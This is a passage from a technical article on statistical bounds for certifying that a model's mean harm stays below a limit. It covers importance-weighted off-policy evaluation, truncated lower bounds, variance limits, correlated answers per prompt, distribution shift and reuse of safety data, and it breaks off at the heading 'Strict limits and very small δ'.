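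If harm has no known upper limit, a test guaranteed to pass models whose mean loss is above the limit with probability at most δ can't pass harmless models more often than that. Suppose such a test passes a harmless model with probability β, and we change the model's behaviour in a small share p of cases so that each of them causes a loss L. A sample of m cases contains none of the changed ones with probability (1 − p)^m, so the test passes the altered model with probability at least β · (1 − p)^m. However small p is, a large enough L puts the mean loss above the limit, so this probability can be at most δ. Since β · (1 − p)^m ≤ δ holds for p as close to zero as we like, β is also at most δ. With δ = 5%, the test would pass a harmless model at most 5% of the time, and passing models at random with probability 5% would give the same guarantee without any data.

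Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general theorem. It covers any family of distributions in which every member has a mean, every number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that if an interval is guaranteed to contain the mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in the family, it must also contain any given number with probability at least 1 − δ.

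The family of all distributions with some finite range meets these conditions, so the fact that every real loss has a limit doesn't help a tester who doesn't know the limit. Finite variance is not enough either. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, points out that the theorem also covers testers who decide after each observation whether to continue, and that the data cannot provide a guaranteed upper limit on the variance. A limit on the loss or its variance therefore has to come from outside the sample.

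### Testing a new policy on old records

A hospital that wants to change its insulin doses would rather not try the new rule on patients first. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each record the weight

w = Π new(a_t | o_t) / old(a_t | o_t), multiplied over the decisions in the record.

Here o_t is what the policy observed before decision t, a_t is the action it took, and the two terms are that action's probabilities under the two policies. The harm measure becomes w · Z. Its mean over old records equals the new policy's mean harm, because the denominator of each record's weight cancels the record's probability under the old policy. The tester needs no model of the patient, since patients respond to a given dose in the same way under both policies.

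*Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) contains a computer-checked proof that this estimate is unbiased and that Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval for it. In the paper's diabetes example, a record is one day with three meals, so the weight is a product of three ratios. The proof requires that the old policy could have produced every record the new one can. An old policy that sets doses by a fixed formula fails this condition unless the doctor varies the doses randomly.

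The weight for a sequence of decisions is the product of the ratios for each decision, so its range can grow quickly as the sequence gets longer. If the new policy can be up to twice as likely as the old one to choose an action, the largest weight is 2 for one decision, 8 for three and 1,048,576 for twenty. The table shows how many records a candidate with no recorded harm needs to pass the test at τ = 5% and δ = 0.05, if Z lies between 0 and 1.

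| Decisions per record | Largest weight | Hoeffding | Maurer-Pontil | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,397 | 346 | 119 |
| 3 | 8 | 38,346 | 1,379 | 478 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 659 trillion | 181 million | 63 million |

The sample size Hoeffding requires grows with the square of the largest weight, while the other two sample sizes grow in proportion to that weight. Gaffke's sample sizes are the smallest possible for a guaranteed upper bound that uses only the range and no random draw. With fewer samples, the test would too often miss a harm of the largest size that occurs slightly more often than τ/b.

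Rejection sampling gives almost the same numbers. The tester keeps each record with probability equal to its weight w divided by the largest weight, so the kept records are distributed as if the new policy had produced them. With one decision per record, the tester keeps half of the records on average and therefore needs about 118 to get the 59 required for the exact binomial test. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses rejection sampling to predict individual outcomes and identifies the loss of usable data as its main drawback.

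Very large weights can also dominate the true mean. In a simulated grid world, Thomas found a trajectory that the new policy produced about half the time and the old policy produced with probability 1.4 × 10^−47. This trajectory accounted for about half of the new policy's mean reward, but it never appeared in about four million records. If its outcome had been harmful, almost none of that harm would have appeared in the records.

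### A lower bound needs no upper limit

If a sample of non-negative data misses an extreme value, the true mean is higher than the sample suggests. An upper bound on the mean may then be too low, but a lower bound is still correct. Lower bounds therefore don't require the data to have an upper limit, and Gaffke's test is valid for them. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) also develops tests that assume only that the data are non-negative.

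Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used this to bound the performance of a new policy. Let X_i be the weighted rewards, scaled so that none is negative. Choose a threshold c and replace every larger value by c, so that Y_i = min(X_i, c). This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. Since Y lies between 0 and c, Maurer and Pontil's inequality applies and gives the lower bound

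mean of Y − sqrt(2V · ln(2/δ) / m) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of Y. The range of the weights has disappeared. A high c widens the last term, and a low c removes too much of the mean. The tester must fix c without looking at the test records, so the method uses one-twentieth of the data to choose it and the rest to compute the bound.

They tried the inequality on 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a simplified version of Mountain Car. The largest possible weighted reward was over a billion, the largest observed one about 316, and the sample mean 0.191. The best threshold was around 100. The 95% lower bounds were:

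| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer-Pontil | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated inequality | 0.154 |

The true mean was already known to lie between 0 and 1, so the first two bounds add no information. Anderson's lower bound depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all records to come from one old policy. The truncated inequality also works with records from several old policies.

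In his dissertation, Thomas applied the truncated inequality to a simulator of website visitors built from a company's data. With 100,000 trajectories, the lower bound on the new advertising policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's observed 0.432%. The new policy's true rate in the simulator was about 0.496%. A guaranteed bound can therefore justify switching to a new policy before anyone has tried it, although the difference here was small and the data set was large.

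### Turning a harm test around

A test that performance is at least ρ, like the one Thomas and colleagues built for policy improvement, can therefore be valid when a test that harm is at most τ is not. If the harm Z lies between 0 and 1, the tester can convert the harm test into a performance test by using w · (1 − Z), where w is the weight. The mean of this quantity is 1 minus the new policy's mean harm, so mean harm is at most 5% exactly when this mean is at least 95%. Because w · (1 − Z) is never negative, a lower bound on its mean needs no upper limit on the weights.

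This works because weights average exactly 1 over all the records the old policy could produce. If the sample misses part of what the new policy would do, the observed weights tend to average less than 1. In the grid world, the missing trajectory made up half of the new policy's behaviour, so the weights in the data would fall far short of 95% and the candidate would fail.

For example, suppose each record has 20 decisions, and the old policy takes an unusual action 1% of the time and the new policy 2%, independently at each decision. Each unusual action doubles the record's weight, so the weight reaches 1,048,576 if all 20 actions are unusual, but about 98% of weights are below 1.7. The table gives the approximate number of records a candidate needs when none shows harm and the weights are spread as expected.

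| Quantity | Method | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on w · Z | Hoeffding | 659 trillion |
| Upper bound on w · Z | Gaffke | 63 million |
| Lower bound on w · (1 − Z) | Truncated inequality | 1,700 |
| Lower bound on w · (1 − Z) | Gaffke | 240 |

Turning the test around can require more data. If the old policy makes one decision by coin flip and the new one always chooses the same option, every weight is 0 or 2. The lower bound then needs about 1,100 records, compared with 119 for the upper bound, because the weights vary so much. The developer knows both policies and can choose the better form beforehand.

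The lower bound also remains valid when the new policy takes actions the old policy never took. Thomas proved that importance sampling then underestimates the mean of a non-negative quantity. An upper bound on harm would leave out, without warning, everything that follows such an action. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the records need only cover what a policy would do to evaluate that policy, but must cover more to find the best one.

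In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) applied the truncated inequality to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. They measured desirable behaviour, so their constraint is also a lower bound. To reduce variance, they used a doubly robust estimate, which subtracts a model's prediction. Because this estimate can be negative, they added a constant to every estimate before truncating and subtracted it from the final bound.

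Their constant depends on the trajectory length and the largest rewards and values, but not on the importance weights, so it can be too small. For example, with an observed value of 0, a prediction of 1 and a weight of 10, the estimate for a single decision is −9 or lower while the constant is 3, so the inequality's condition fails. They also set the thresholds by hand, which preserves the guarantee only if they didn't use the test records to choose them.

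### When clipping changes the question

Truncating large harms can make an upper bound on the mean harm too low. If a tester replaces every weighted harm above c with c, the resulting bound is valid for the mean of min(w · Z, c), which may be far below the mean harm. The gap is largest when rare, severe cases cause most of the harm. Clipping financial losses has the same effect. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) gives the examples of catastrophic insurance claims and satellite positioning errors, where the apparent outliers belong to the population and removing them changes the quantity being estimated.

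Clipping values at c keeps the upper bound on the mean valid if no value can exceed c. Raising very low values to a fixed minimum also keeps it valid, because this can only raise the mean. If values can exceed c, the tester has to add an allowance for the excess that clipping removes. If the mean of Z² is at most v, clipping lowers the mean by at most v/(4c), since z − c never exceeds z²/(4c). Adding v/(4c) to the upper bound restores the guarantee, but the tester has to get v from a source other than the data.

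Smoother ways of shrinking the weights raise the same question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that smooths the weights logarithmically, with bounds that still hold when the same data are used to select a policy.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate is an average of observed harms and stays between 0 and 1 however large the weights are. But the estimate is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the result is the harm under the old policy. Bounds built on it are therefore approximate. In Thomas's grid-world experiments, it usually had a much smaller error than ordinary importance sampling, but in the case with the missing trajectory it had barely moved from the old policy's value after four million records. The estimate can also be too high or too low when the old policy never takes some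 action. For example, if the new policy causes harm half the time, always through an action missing from the records, the estimate is zero.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that guaranteed off-policy bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics, and uses the bootstrap instead. *PERRY* (2025) computes intervals from both real and synthetic records.

### A known limit on the variance

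A tester who knows that the variance is at most σ² can compute a guaranteed upper bound without a range. The bound is the sample mean plus σ · sqrt((1 − δ)/(δm)), which follows from the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. The margin grows quickly as δ shrinks, because one extreme value can move the sample mean a long way.

The *median-of-means* estimator reduces this problem. The tester divides the observations into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A single extreme value can distort only its own block's average, and the median is far too low only if more than half of the averages are. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that one average is far too low, and the binomial distribution then gives a bound on the probability that more than half are.

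In 2012 the mathematician Olivier Catoni proposed a more efficient estimator. It is the number θ that solves

Σ ψ(s · (Z_i − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with the sign reversed on the negative side. The constant s depends on σ, m and δ. For large deviations ψ grows only logarithmically, so an extreme value has little influence. And since exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, Markov's inequality needs only the mean and the variance. The table gives the margins as multiples of σ/√m in large samples, with the best number of blocks for the median.

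| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Catoni | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Median of means | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Sample mean with Chebyshev | 4.4 | 31.6 |

The median of means is no better than the plain mean at δ = 0.05 and improves on it only when δ is smaller.

With importance weights, the developer can often calculate a variance limit instead of assuming one. The developer adds up new(a | o)² / old(a | o) over all actions a for each situation. If this sum never exceeds 1 + κ, the mean of w² over T decisions is at most (1 + κ)^T. In the example with unusual actions, κ is 0.0101 and the limit is 1.22. Catoni's estimator then passes a candidate with no recorded harm after about 2,900 records, compared with 240 for Gaffke's lower bound and 63 million for an upper bound based on the range.

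Nobody can calculate an upper limit on financial losses, and a wrong guess breaks the test's guarantee. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that, by the Bahadur-Savage theorem, a limit on some moment of the distribution must be known. This condition can be weaker than a limit on the variance, but the test then needs more data. If the tester can limit only the mean of |Z − μ|^1.5, where Z is the measured harm and μ is its mean, the margin shrinks like m^(−1/3) with m data points, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

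Hammouda and colleagues replaced the variance limit with an assumption about where the variance comes from. Their parameter α is roughly the share of the variance that moderate deviations contribute. The shortest possible interval has a width proportional to σ · sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (mα)), as if the sample had only mα observations. Their method estimates σ from the data, but the tester must choose a lower limit for α in advance, and they proved that no method can learn α from the sample. Their construction uses a population with a rare component, which can make up as little as 1.5% of the population when there are 200 observations and δ = 0.05. A sample then contains three observations from the rare component on average, but about one sample in twenty contains none.

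*Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) proves a related result for samples with missing values. An interval that is valid for every distribution within a variance limit stays about as wide even when the actual data have much lighter tails. Allowing for severe cases therefore makes the interval less precise, even when there are none.

### Counting severe cases

The safest remedy is often to change the harm measure openly. The trading firm could require that at most 5% of cases lose more than 1,000 euros. Each case then counts as either harmful or not, so the exact binomial test applies however large the losses are. A model passes if none of 59 cases has such a loss.

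This limits how often severe losses occur but not how severe they are. The model that loses 100,000 euros once in 10,000 cases would correctly pass, although its mean loss is too high. The firm can add a stricter limit for larger losses, such as 0.1% for those above 50,000 euros, but verifying that limit takes 2,995 cases with no loss of that size. Only a control outside the test, such as insurance or a cap on the size of trades, can limit the size of losses above the highest threshold. A cap on trades would also provide the upper limit b that the Hoeffding bound requires.

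### Learned cost models

The language-model test by Chittepu and colleagues used Student's t on costs that came from a learned model and had no stated range. Clipping the costs would give them a range. This is less objectionable than clipping amounts of money, because a cost of 20 does not mean twice the harm of a cost of 10. The developer has to fix the cap before the safety test, and the limit then applies to the mean of the clipped cost.

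The way such a model learns suggests a better scale. It estimates the probability that people would judge answer A more harmful than answer B as

1 / (1 + exp(cost of B − cost of A)).

This probability can serve as the harm measure for A if B is a fixed reference answer to each prompt, such as one that reviewers consider barely acceptable. It lies between 0 and 1, so Gaffke's bound applies. It also doesn't change when a constant is added to all the costs, so it no longer matters that a mean cost of zero has no fixed meaning. The bound still covers only the model's estimate of human judgement, so any error in that estimate carries over to the test.

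## What if the observations are dependent, or the safety data are used again?

Testers often sample several answers to each prompt to get more data from a language model. Ten answers to one prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together, so they carry less information than answers to ten different prompts. Most of the bounds covered so far assume independent observations, and even those that allow some dependence can fail on such data.

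### Many answers to few prompts

Suppose each prompt gets k answers, each with variance σ², and any two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides by k²:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = (σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the k answers to a prompt were independent, their mean would have variance σ²/k. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which is called the *design effect*. For 100 prompts with 10 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent ones. Sampling more answers per prompt barely helps, because 100 prompts with this correlation can never provide more information than 200 independent answers.

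Measured design effects vary widely. *DROP* is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which makes the questions equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to 407 independent answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no such effect in votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots, because prompts there rarely repeat.

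Repeated judgements of the same answer are even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. The ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### How the bounds fail

Suppose 2 in 21 prompts are dangerous for a model. It answers these harmfully 52.5% of the time and never answers any other prompt harmfully. Its overall harm rate is 5%, exactly at the limit, and the correlation between two answers to the same prompt is 0.5. The table shows how often this model passes at δ = 0.05 if the tester uses 100 prompts and treats all answers as independent.

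| Test | 10 answers per prompt | 100 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial or Gaffke | 25% | 42% |
| Maurer-Pontil | 7% | 36% |
| Hoeffding | 0.3% | 23% |

Hoeffding's bound still holds with ten answers per prompt only because its margin is so wide. Its proof fails because the expectation of the exponential doesn't factor into a product when the observations are dependent. As the number of answers per prompt grows, every margin shrinks towards zero while the uncertainty about the prompts remains, so the probability of a false pass approaches 52% for all these tests.

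Betting also fails if the gambler bets on one answer at a time. The method requires the expected harm of each answer to be the same regardless of the earlier answers, but one harmful answer from this model raises the expected harm of the next answer to the same prompt from 5% to 52.5%.

### One observation per prompt

The remedy is to average the harm over all answers to a prompt and treat each average as a single observation between 0 and 1. If the prompts are independent, so are the averages, and every bound for graded harm applies again with m = 100. The exact binomial test does not apply, because it requires each observation to be 0 or 1, and an average can be 0.3. To use that test, a tester can keep one randomly chosen answer per prompt.

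Hoeffding's test needs 600 observations to pass a model at the 5% limit, even if no answer is harmful, so 100 prompts are too few. Gaffke's bound needs 59 prompts if no answer is harmful, and 72 if half the answers to one prompt are. Extra answers to the same prompt help only by making that prompt's average more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers per prompt reduce the variance by 45% compared with one answer, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than half. It is therefore better to collect 1,000 answers from 1,000 different prompts than from 100.

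The tester also has to group observations at the right level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that many safety prompts come from a few templates, so the unit may have to be the template rather than the prompt. When an expert attacks a model with a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Published results do not always make the unit clear. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating this as a rate per prompt gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer.

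Groups of unequal size need more care. If some patients have two scans and others have forty, averaging within patients gives the mean harm per patient, which can differ from the mean per scan. To test the rate per scan, the tester can compute for each patient

total harm − τ · number of scans.

The mean of this quantity over patients is at most zero exactly when the harm per scan is at most τ. The quantity's range depends on the maximum number of scans per patient, which the tester has to know or cap.

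Kaur advises against skipping the averaging and running the exact binomial test with 182 in place of 1,000, because the design effect only corrects a variance, and the binomial test needs a whole number of independent trials. The tester also needs a value for the correlation, and a sample without harm gives no information about it.

For approximate bounds, the bootstrap can resample whole prompts with all their answers, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does. Clustered standard errors are another option, but they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that tests with 11 to 20 clusters have error rates of 8% to 12% instead of the nominal 5%.

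### Data that arrive in sequence

Some dependence between observations is harmless. Suppose a hospital keeps adjusting its dosing policy while it collects records, and a developer uses those records to test a new policy. Each record's importance weight uses the dosing probabilities in force at the time. The variance of the weighted harm then depends on earlier results, but its expected value is always the new policy's mean harm, provided the patients are independent.

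Hoeffding's margin remains valid for such data. The proof conditions on the first m − 1 observations, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the last exponential factor as before, whatever the earlier results were. Removing that factor leaves the same problem with one fewer observation, and repeating the step m times gives the original bound. This result is *Azuma's inequality*, which Kazuoki Azuma published in 1967. If the expected harm changes over time, the inequality still bounds the average of the expected values.

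Betting bounds also remain valid here, because the expected harm stays constant. Gaffke's bound does not allow this kind of dependence, as Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas point out. A contrived example shows how it can fail. A model causes a complete harm in 5% of cases, but if the first 59 cases are all harmless, it switches to a harm of exactly 5% in every case. Its expected harm is always 5%. With 93 observations, Gaffke's test passes this model in two situations:

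- The first 59 cases are harmless, which happens with probability 4.8%.
- There is exactly one complete harm among the first 59 cases and none in the other 34, which happens with probability 2.6%.

The total is 7.5%, which exceeds the permitted 5%.

Ming and colleagues describe an exception in which Gaffke's test still works. The observations may share a random influence, such as the calibration of a scanner, if they are independent once its value is known and the hypothesis being tested holds for every possible value. Answers to a shared prompt don't meet the second condition, because the expected harm is far below 5% on most prompts.

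### Drawing from a finite archive

Observations drawn without replacement from an archive are also dependent, but this dependence helps the tester because each draw leaves less of the archive unknown. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026) recount in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* that Hoeffding proved in 1963 that his bound still holds for such draws. In 1974, Robert Serfling tightened the bound by replacing m with m/(1 − (m − 1)/N), where N is the size of the archive.

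For an archive of 1,000 scans and a limit of 5%, Serfling's correction lowers the number of harmless scans needed from 600 to 376. If harm is yes-or-no, using the exact probability of drawing no harmful scan lowers the number from 59 to 56. Betting also works if the gambler compares each draw with the mean that the remaining scans would have if the archive's mean were θ. These bounds apply only to the archive itself, so a tester who wants a guarantee for future patients must treat the archive as a sample and use the ordinary bounds.

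### When the population changes

Kaur points out that if nothing is known about how the test cases relate to later ones, even a test that finds no harm gives no upper bound on the harm after release.

Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, developed bounds for *demographic shift*, in which the shares of known groups change but the cases within each group stay the same. Each record gets the weight

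w = new share of its group / old share of its group,

and the weighted harm has the same mean as the harm in the new population. (If the harm is defined only for some records, such as malignant tumours, the shares refer to those records.)

In the earlier example of two hospitals with miss rates of 1% and 7%, each supplied half of the safety data. If the second supplies 80% of future scans, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and the mean harm rises from 4% to 5.8%, so the classifier should fail. The larger weight also widens the range of possible harm values to 1.6, so a candidate with no recorded harm would need 1,534 observations instead of 600 to pass Hoeffding's test, and 95 instead of 59 to pass Gaffke's.

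If the developer knows only that the second hospital's share will be between 50% and 80%, the tester can compute the bound for every share in that range and use the highest. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because only the bound for the true share has to be right.

Giguere tested the method on the Brazilian student records described earlier, with limits on unequal treatment of men and women. After training, Giguere searched for the permitted change in the students' racial composition that would make each model's behaviour worst. Under these changes, standard Seldonian algorithms broke their limits. The adjusted ones generally kept them, but were less accurate and needed more data. Each setting had only 25 trials, so even zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

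The method requires a group label for every record and a reliable range for the new group shares. It treats some proportions estimated from the data as exact and doesn't cover changes within a group, such as a new type of scanner. Later work often assumes that the population stays the same. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) lists independent, identically distributed data as its first assumption and leaves changes in people's features or group shares to future work.

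### Testing several candidates on the same data

An ordinary test at level δ no longer has its guarantee when the safety data are used to choose among many candidates. If the K candidates are fixed in advance, the tester can restore the guarantee with the union bound by testing each one at level δ/K. The probability that any harmful candidate passes is then at most δ, so the developer can return any candidate that passes. The table gives the number of harmless observations a candidate needs at the 5% limit with δ = 0.05.

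| Candidates tested | Hoeffding | Exact binomial or Gaffke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 59 |
| 10 | 1,060 | 104 |
| 100 | 1,521 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | 194 |

The amount of data needed grows slowly with K because K enters only through ln(K/δ). Testing 100 candidates takes about two and a half times as much data as testing one, with either bound. Most algorithms split the data instead, because the simple union bound needs a finite list of candidates and training usually searches over a continuous range of parameters.

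### Trying again after No Solution Found

If a candidate fails and the developer wants to improve it and test again, UMass warns that the next run must use entirely new safety data. A developer who has seen which cases failed can train a model that handles exactly those cases, and the old data would then show no harm even if similar cases still go wrong.

Using new data for each test keeps each test valid, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of tests. If a developer tests ten harmful candidates in turn, each on new data at δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one passes can reach 40%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer has to divide that 5% among the attempts before the first test, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one. A candidate with no recorded harm then needs 72 observations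 to pass the exact test on the first attempt, 86 on the second and 99 on the third.

With such a budget, the developer can even reuse the same safety data, provided that the test reveals only whether the candidate passed and testing stops at the first pass. The only new information after a failure is that the candidate failed, so the training procedure can produce only one next candidate. The list of candidates is therefore fixed in advance, and the union bound applies. This argument fails if the developer sees the value of the bound or any of the records, because the next candidate could then depend on the data in countless ways.

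### Looking repeatedly is not the same as adapting

With a confidence sequence, the developer can check one fixed candidate repeatedly but can't change it in response to the data. Ville's inequality limits the probability that one harmful model ever looks safe, but each additional model has its own chance of wrongly looking safe.

Suppose a candidate has not passed after 300 records, and the developer uses those records to train a better one. The records are now training data, and the gambler's winnings from them are not evidence about the new model, so betting has to start again at record 301 with a wealth of 1. The new test is valid because the new model was fixed before the first bet on it, but the test needs its own share of the error budget. UMass lists better ways of reusing safety data as an open problem and mentions confidence sequences and the *reusable holdout*, which adds random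 noise to answers about held-out data.

### Choosing with added noise

*SNPL* uses such noise to choose and test decision policies on the same data. Its selection step is *stable*, meaning that changing one record changes the probability of any selection by at most a factor of exp(ε). If ε is small, the selection reveals little about the records, and a slightly stricter error level corrects for reusing them. With the paper's settings, an error level of 10% becomes about 8.1%.

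The algorithm works through a fixed list of policies. For each one, it computes a lower bound on how well the policy meets its constraints, adds noise, and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. It stops once it has kept ten. It then computes the bounds for these ten without noise, using all the data, and returns the best policy that meets every constraint, or the existing policy if none does. The union bound in this last step covers only ten policies.

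The main experiment used data from a technology company deciding which users should receive text messages. An acceptable policy, out of 2,949, had to improve user retention without raising costs too much. In 300 simulations with 12,000 records each, the guaranteed version of *SNPL* found an acceptable policy 99.3% of the time. Splitting the data, or using a union bound over all the policies, succeeded at most 34% of the time. None of these methods returned an unsafe policy. With 4,000 records, in a version based on the normal approximation, the union bound over all the policies gave larger improvements than *SNPL*.

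The noise probably contributes little to this success. The paper's formulas give it a scale of at least 29 at 12,000 records, while the bounds it is added to lie roughly between −1 and 1. The ten policies are therefore almost a random choice, and most of the advantage over the full union bound must come from testing ten policies instead of 2,949. A tester who drew ten policies at random beforehand would probably do about as well here, without any correction for stability. The experiment also avoided only one of two data splits, because the company had already used most of its 1.2 million records to build the list of policies.

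### Limits that combine several means

Some limits involve more than one mean. Under a rule from United States labour law, for example, the rate at which a model selects one group should be at least 80% of the rate for any other. With selection rates p for women and q for men, the model is acceptable if

0.8 − min(p/q, q/p) ≤ 0.

No single record gives an unbiased estimate of a ratio, so the tester can't simply average a harm measure. Giguere's solution has three steps:

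1. Compute a confidence interval for each of the k means at error level δ/k. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Combine the intervals according to the formula, always assuming the worst case. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then x − y lies in [a − d, b − c]. For positive numbers, x/y lies in [a/d, b/c].
3. Pass the candidate if the upper end of the final interval is at most zero.

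A program can do this for any formula the user types in. If the interval for a denominator contains zero, the ratio has no finite bound and the candidate fails.

Suppose a model selects 48% of 1,000 women and 50% of 1,000 men. Each rate gets an error level of 2.5%, or 1.25% for each end of its interval, so Hoeffding's margin is 4.7 percentage points. In the worst case, the rates are 43.3% for women and 54.7% for men. Their ratio is 0.79, just under the threshold of 0.8, so the model fails. With the same observed rates, it would pass with 1,110 people in each group, or with roughly 650 if the test used exact binomial intervals.

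The method loses precision because it assumes that every mean is at its worst value at the same time. For the difference between two groups of equal size and variance, the combined margin is twice that of one group, whereas the standard error grows only by a factor of √2. This alone doubles the data needed. The loss can be greater if the same mean appears more than once, because the calculation treats each appearance as a separate unknown. If x lies in [a, b], for example, the calculated interval for x − x is [a − b, b − a], although the true value is zero.

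Rewriting the limit can avoid some of this loss. The 80% rule is equivalent to two linear conditions, 0.8q − p ≤ 0 and 0.8p − q ≤ 0. The tester can pair each woman with a man and treat 0.8 times his result minus hers as one observation, with a range of 1.8. Hoeffding's test then needs 759 pairs instead of 1,110 people in each group. The tester can check the second condition on the same pairs with the roles reversed. Both tests can use the full δ, because a harmful model violates at least one condition and could be accepted only by passing that condition's test by mistake. By the same argument, the algorithms for job applicants did not need to divide δ between their two bounds. When the groups differ in size, pairing leaves part of the larger group unused, and it works only for limits that can be rewritten in linear form.

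## How much data does each bound save?

In the running example, replacing Hoeffding's bound with the exact binomial test cuts the data needed by a factor of 8 to 11, depending on how much harm there is in the sample. The factor is only about 2 for data as noisy as coin flips, and it is in the hundreds for very strict limits.

### The large-sample ratio

Hoeffding's margin is (b − a) · sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2m)). In large samples, the best bounds have a margin close to z · σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the harm measure and z is the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution. Proofs by Ming and colleagues and by Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas show that Gaffke's bound and GE-betting both approach this margin.

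Suppose a candidate needs a margin of t to pass. Setting each formula equal to t and solving for m gives (b − a)² · ln(1/δ) / (2t²) observations for Hoeffding and z²σ²/t² for a bound of normal width. Dividing the first by the second cancels t:

ratio = ((b − a)² / σ²) · ln(1/δ) / (2z²).

At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996 and z² is 2.706. The ratio is 2.2 when the variance is at its maximum, (b − a)²/4, and is inversely proportional to the variance. The table gives the ratio for harm between 0 and 1.

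| Harm measure | Variance | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, 50% | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Yes-or-no, 5% | 0.0475 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Yes-or-no, 1% | 0.0099 | 55.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| Graded, standard deviation of 3 points | 0.0009 | 615 | 402 | 340 |

The ratio is the product of the two losses in Hoeffding's bound: (b − a)²/(4σ²) for the variance, which does not depend on δ, and 2 · ln(1/δ)/z² for the exponential. As δ shrinks, the second factor falls from 2.2 at δ = 0.05 towards 1, because a normal tail probability is close to exp(−z²/2) when z is large. The ratio therefore falls towards the first factor, and even a very cautious user keeps the whole saving from the variance.

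A range that is wide compared with the standard deviation raises the ratio too, as in the job-applicant simulation by Thomas and colleagues.

### The running example

The next table shows the smallest samples that pass at τ = 5% and δ = 0.05. The number after each sample size is the probability that a classifier with a harm rate of exactly 5% passes the same test.

| Bound | No harm observed | False pass | About 2% observed | False pass |
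|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | below 0.0001% | 1,665 | below 0.0001% |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer-Pontil) | 174 | 0.01% | 600 | 0.01% |
| Chernoff, relative-entropy (KL) form | 59 | 4.8% | 250 | 1.3% |
| Exact binomial, same as Gaffke | 59 | 4.8% | 200 | 2.6% |
| Student's t | 2 | 90% | 100 | 12% |

Student's t halves the data in the 2% case only by accepting a 12% risk of a false pass.

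The large-sample formula predicts the exact test's saving fairly well if we use the variance at the harm limit, 0.0475, even when the sample shows only 2% harm. This is the relevant variance because a guaranteed test has to reject a model whose harm rate is at the limit. The formula then predicts that Hoeffding's test needs 11.7 times as many observations as the exact test. The actual ratio is 10.2 with no harm, 8.3 with 2% harm and about 11 with 4% harm, where the exact test needs roughly 1,350 observations and Hoeffding's needs 14,979.

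For graded harm, the formula can greatly overestimate the saving. It gives a factor of 615 for the tumour-outlining model, whose standard deviation is 3 percentage points. The actual factor with Gaffke's bound is about 50, because a guaranteed test has to allow for rare severe misses.

### Strict limits and very small δ

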